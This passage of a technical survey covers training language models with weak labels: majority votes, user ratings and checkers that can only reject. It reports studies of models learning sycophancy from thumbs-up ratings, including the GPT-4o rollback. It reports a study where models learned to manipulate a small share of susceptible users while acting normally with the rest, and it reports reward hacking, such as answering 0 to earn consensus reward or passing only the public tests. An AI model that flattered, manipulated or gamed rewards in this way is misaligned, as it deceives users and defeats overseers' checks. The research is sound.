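Wilson and colleagues measured these directions before training, with majority votes as the weak labels. They split the prompts into two halves and computed the cosine between the updates from each half, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Even two gold updates disagree considerably, because they come from different prompts, so their cosine is the fair standard for the votes. The last column corrects for this sampling noise and estimates the agreement with unlimited prompts:

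| Model | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Corrected agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

The votes were often wrong, but a wrong label has little influence even on its own prompt. In batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 prompts, and by a first-order estimate the vote update still improved the expected gold reward on 82% of them.

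The comparison covers only prompts on which some samples were right and others wrong, because gold labels give GRPO no gradient on the rest. Votes still produce a gradient on many of the remaining prompts. Including those prompts left the average direction for Qwen3-4B-Base almost unchanged but raised the misdirection in a single batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

A second experiment varied the kind of error. On the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base answers, Wilson and colleagues flipped gold rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct:

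| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Corrected agreement with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |

Values above 1 are sampling error. With a fifth of the rewards wrong, random flips left the direction of the update intact, while the length rule nearly destroyed it. The reward model's errors were even more coherent than the length rule's, yet its update was only slightly wrong in direction. A shared error also has to be large relative to the gold signal to do much harm in one step, though a small one can still matter if training repeats it for thousands of steps.

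### Why matching updates don't give matching policies

Votes and gold labels also agreed closely at step 20 of training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote update contained 98% of the gold component and pointed about 14 degrees away from the gold update. Training on gold labels still gave better final results, most clearly when answers were chosen by a vote over 64 attempts from the trained policy. Doubling the vote run's batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap, so errors in the direction of individual updates probably aren't the cause.

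Errors may build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between vote errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than they would in a random walk. The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with random rewards.

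The damage is greater in longer runs. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models with GRPO, using majority votes as labels. The models' accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the votes became less accurate before the fall. Training stayed stable when the researchers masked the wrong votes, which is direct evidence that those labels caused the collapse.

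These findings are compatible with the gradient measurements if errors that look unrelated in one batch gradually align over training. Ding's model of collapse describes one way this could happen, in which a preference shared across prompts reinforces itself. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect problems when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate.

Practitioners can use a few hundred gold labels to look for shared errors. They list features that might mislead the labeller, such as length, format or agreement with the user, and count how often the wrongly chosen answers have them. Suppose 60 of 300 labels are wrong, and the wrongly chosen answer is longer in 45 of those 60 pairs. If the answer that the gold label rejects is longer in half of all pairs, random errors would produce about 30 such cases, give or take 4. The labeller therefore has a length bias, which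 a larger batch won't remove.

The labels should also be recent. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the step-20 answers with the untrained model's majority votes. These labels were almost as accurate as those from current votes (33% correct against 35%), but they provided only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98% for current votes.

### User approval as a shared error

User ratings are plentiful, but their errors are likely to lean in the same direction. A user who shows the model a tactless draft of a note to a colleague may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to honest criticism, and other users will do the same with business plans and poems. Over 1,000 prompts, unrelated errors of size 1 add up to only about 32 because they partly cancel, while a shared error of 0.1 per prompt adds up to 100.

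*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Because the update combined these changes, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

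The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but a trial that measures approval can't detect a fault that raises it. Offline evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models with KTO on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem.

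Someone other than the user has to judge a sample of the rated answers to check whether the ratings reward agreement. One useful test is to ask the same question with opposite opinions attached. If users approve of different answers depending on the opinion, even though the facts are the same, the ratings reward agreement.

### The model must already have the skill

Reinforcement learning on weak labels works mainly by increasing the frequency of good behaviour that the policy already shows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on maths, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

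One set of runs used correct labels but as few as eight problems. The researchers recorded the saturation step, at which the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, and the accuracy gained by then:

| Model | Training problems | Saturation step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | 302 | 29.7 (MATH-500) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | 55 | 10.8 (MATH-500) |
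| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 14.5 (SCP-Hard) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 1.8 (SCP-Hard) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 19.8 (Largest Island) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 1.8 (Largest Island) |

The Llama models quickly earned nearly full reward on the eight problems but generalised less to new ones, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorisation. Quantum Lock, another graph puzzle, was an exception, with Llama gaining 10.1 points and Qwen 8.3.

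Some of Qwen's gain probably depends little on the subject of the training problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight science problems raised its MATH-500 score by 25.3 points, almost as much as training on eight maths problems did. Eight science problems can't teach much maths, so the model must already have had most of the ability, or needed only to finish its answers in a readable form.

The models differed in the same way when some labels were wrong. The researchers took a chosen share of 2,048 problems and replaced the correct answer to each with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did about as well with 30% of the answers replaced as with none. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% replaced, but Llama got worse on those subjects once 50% were replaced, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. These percentages aren't comparable with Wilson and colleagues'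 flip rates, because replacing half of the answer keys leaves the other half of the problems intact, while flipping half of all individual rewards at random leaves no signal.

On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with heavily corrupted answer keys as with clean ones, so a rising reward could not be used to detect bad labels. When majority votes served as the reward, only the maths-specialised Qwen model kept its gains. Qwen2.5-3B ended up answering 0 to science questions, which earned full reward because every sample agreed. It did so even after correctly working out an answer of 68.4 grams in its reasoning.

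### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so too little variety to explore did not explain Llama's weaker results. On maths, the models differed in what the paper calls reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the written steps justify the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model judged that many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them.

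Faithfulness alone did not separate the models on science, where nearly all scored high, or on graph puzzles, where Qwen and Llama scored similarly. The researchers then measured variety among only the faithful answers, and the model that generalised best scored highest in all three subjects. This combined measure needs testing on other model families, because each measurement used only eight prompts with 16 answers each and the researchers introduced it after simpler measures had failed.

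The researchers then tried to fix the model that had failed most consistently. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Base, they compared fine-tuning on long reasoning traces with fine-tuning on final solutions alone, using the same 43,500 maths prompts. Before fine-tuning, they pretrained some versions on an additional 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After fine-tuning, they applied GRPO with eight problems, with majority votes, or with 70% of the answer keys corrupted.

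Fine-tuning on reasoning traces produced modest gains with scarce data and with votes, but not with corrupted keys. Adding the mathematical pretraining first gave the best results in all three settings. When the same pretraining was followed by fine-tuning on final solutions instead, it helped a little with corrupted keys and failed in the other two settings, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Faithfulness rose along with accuracy, though the model may also have learned other useful habits from the traces.

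The repair also used a lot of ground truth, because the researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer. Weak labels were adequate for the last stage of training, after 43,500 verified solutions had prepared the model.

A short pilot can reveal the problem early. If the training reward levels off within the first hundred steps while accuracy on separate gold-labelled problems stays flat, more training on the same labels is unlikely to help. If the reward rises just as fast in a second pilot with deliberately wrong labels, the model is memorising. Reading a few dozen correct answers to check whether the reasoning leads to the result takes even less effort.

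### Spending a small budget of gold labels

A team that can get gold labels for only some prompts has to choose which prompts to label. Wang and colleagues rank prompts by how much a gold label would change the update. For each group of answers, they compute the GRPO advantages under the gold label and under the majority vote, and measure the distance between the two lists.

Suppose eight attempts at the train question give 86.4 km/h five times, the correct 72 twice and 75 once. The vote rewards the wrong majority and penalises the two correct solutions, so the distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. The distance would be 2.8 if none of the attempts were correct, because gold labels would then produce no update, and zero if the majority were correct. The measure is therefore largest on prompts where the vote suppresses a correct minority.

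Calculating this distance requires the gold label, so CARE trains two small classifiers to predict the distance, using the policy's hidden states, the lengths of its answers and the pattern of its votes. If a prompt's majority answer looks reliable, CARE keeps that answer as the label and weights it according to its estimated reliability. Of the remaining prompts, it sends those with the largest predicted distance for gold labelling and drops the rest.

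With gold labels for 20% of the prompts, the averages on six maths benchmarks were:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% gold at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, 20% gold | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All gold | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE recovered 91%, 85% and 95% of the gain from full gold labelling, compared with 70%, 66% and 58% for votes alone. Randomly chosen gold labels brought essentially no improvement over votes, because the remaining 80% of prompts still carried the wrong majorities.

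Removing bad labels seems to matter at least as much as adding good ones. Random selection worked better when the researchers discarded every vote and trained only on the gold-labelled prompts. CARE also beat a method that picked prompts by the true distance but kept the votes for the remaining prompts. Careful selection helped too, since results fell when a random choice replaced the second classifier. With a 40% budget, the 1.7-billion-parameter model matched its results under full gold labelling.

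Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint, and identifying that checkpoint also requires gold labels. It is sensible to keep some of these labels out of training. With 200 held-out labels, an error rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a deteriorating labeller but not to choose between two similar checkpoints.

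### Checkers that can only reject

Ground truth may also be available in one direction only. A program that fails a test is wrong, but a program that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured the difference on answers from Qwen3-4B:

| Task and checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
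|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, the model as its own checker | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

False acceptances are dangerous because the policy can learn what passes. A program that handles only the public examples earns full reward, and the same shortcut works on many problems. Xu and colleagues therefore train only on rejections. For each rejected answer $y$, their method, NOPO, uses the loss

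$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ of the $G$ answers in the group passed the checker. Apart from the constants, the logarithm is the DPO loss without its chosen answer. Its push weakens as the rejected answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The factor $c/G$ limits the other risk of training on failures, which is that probability may move to new failures. If two of eight programs pass, the six rejections get a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the group has no effect.

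NOPO's benefit depends on how many attempts the user can make. Averaged over five benchmarks, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9% using the same checks. On CodeContests, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, and NOPO raised it only to 26.9%. With 512 attempts, NOPO raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%.

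Training on rejections therefore kept and widened the range of solutions but did little to help the policy pick the right one. This is useful if a complete checker or a person later selects among many attempts. If users see only one answer, the accepted programs were worth training on despite their errors, at least on CodeContests, where about four in five were correct. But GRPO's gains mostly disappeared on new programming benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, the average chance of success within 16 attempts on three other sets was 23.7% for the starting model, 23.3% with GRPO and 29.5% with NOPO. The main comparison has no run with complete tests, so the share of the gold-label gain achieved is unknown.

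Anyone planning to use such a checker should verify separate samples of its acceptances and rejections, because the difference between its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates matters here and the overall error rate does not show it. A new sample of acceptances should be verified during training, since the policy may get better at passing the checker without getting better at the task.

### What carries over to DPO

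Wilson, Rahman, Wang and their colleagues ran all of these experiments with GRPO, and NOPO also samples fresh answers throughout training. The $1-2e$ result carries over to preference losses only in part. On a pair with margin $m$ under the right label, random flips change DPO's average push to

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - e$$

At the start of training, $m$ is zero and the push is $0.5\,(1-2e)$, the same shrinkage as in GRPO. With $e = 0.3$, the push at a margin of 0.5 is 21% of what it would be with clean labels, and at a margin of 1 it reverses direction. The update then reduces the margin on pairs that the policy has learned well while still increasing it on others, so random flips change the direction of the total update once training is under way.

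The factor $1-2e$ has a different effect in the other losses. In IPO, it shrinks the target for the log-ratio gap, while KTO keeps the exact factor throughout training if good and bad answers have equal weights.

Experiments with DPO support parts of the account. DPO tolerated randomly flipped labels fairly well in Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test but not on UltraFeedback, perhaps because offline training reuses the same mislabelled pairs. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings shows that DPO exaggerates a feature that all the pairs share. However, Tao and Li's results with a small labeller show that patterned errors can also be less harmful than random ones.

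There is less evidence on how the starting model affects DPO. In Tu and colleagues' study, one round of DPO with verifier labels helped Qwen2.5-7B far more than Llama-3.1-8B. The two models differ in the same way under GRPO, but the labels in the DPO result were gold rather than weak. CARE chooses prompts using GRPO's group advantages, so it would need a different measure for preference pairs. Dropping doubtful labels is simpler and has worked with DPO, both in Afzali and colleagues' confidence filter and in ScPO's vote threshold.
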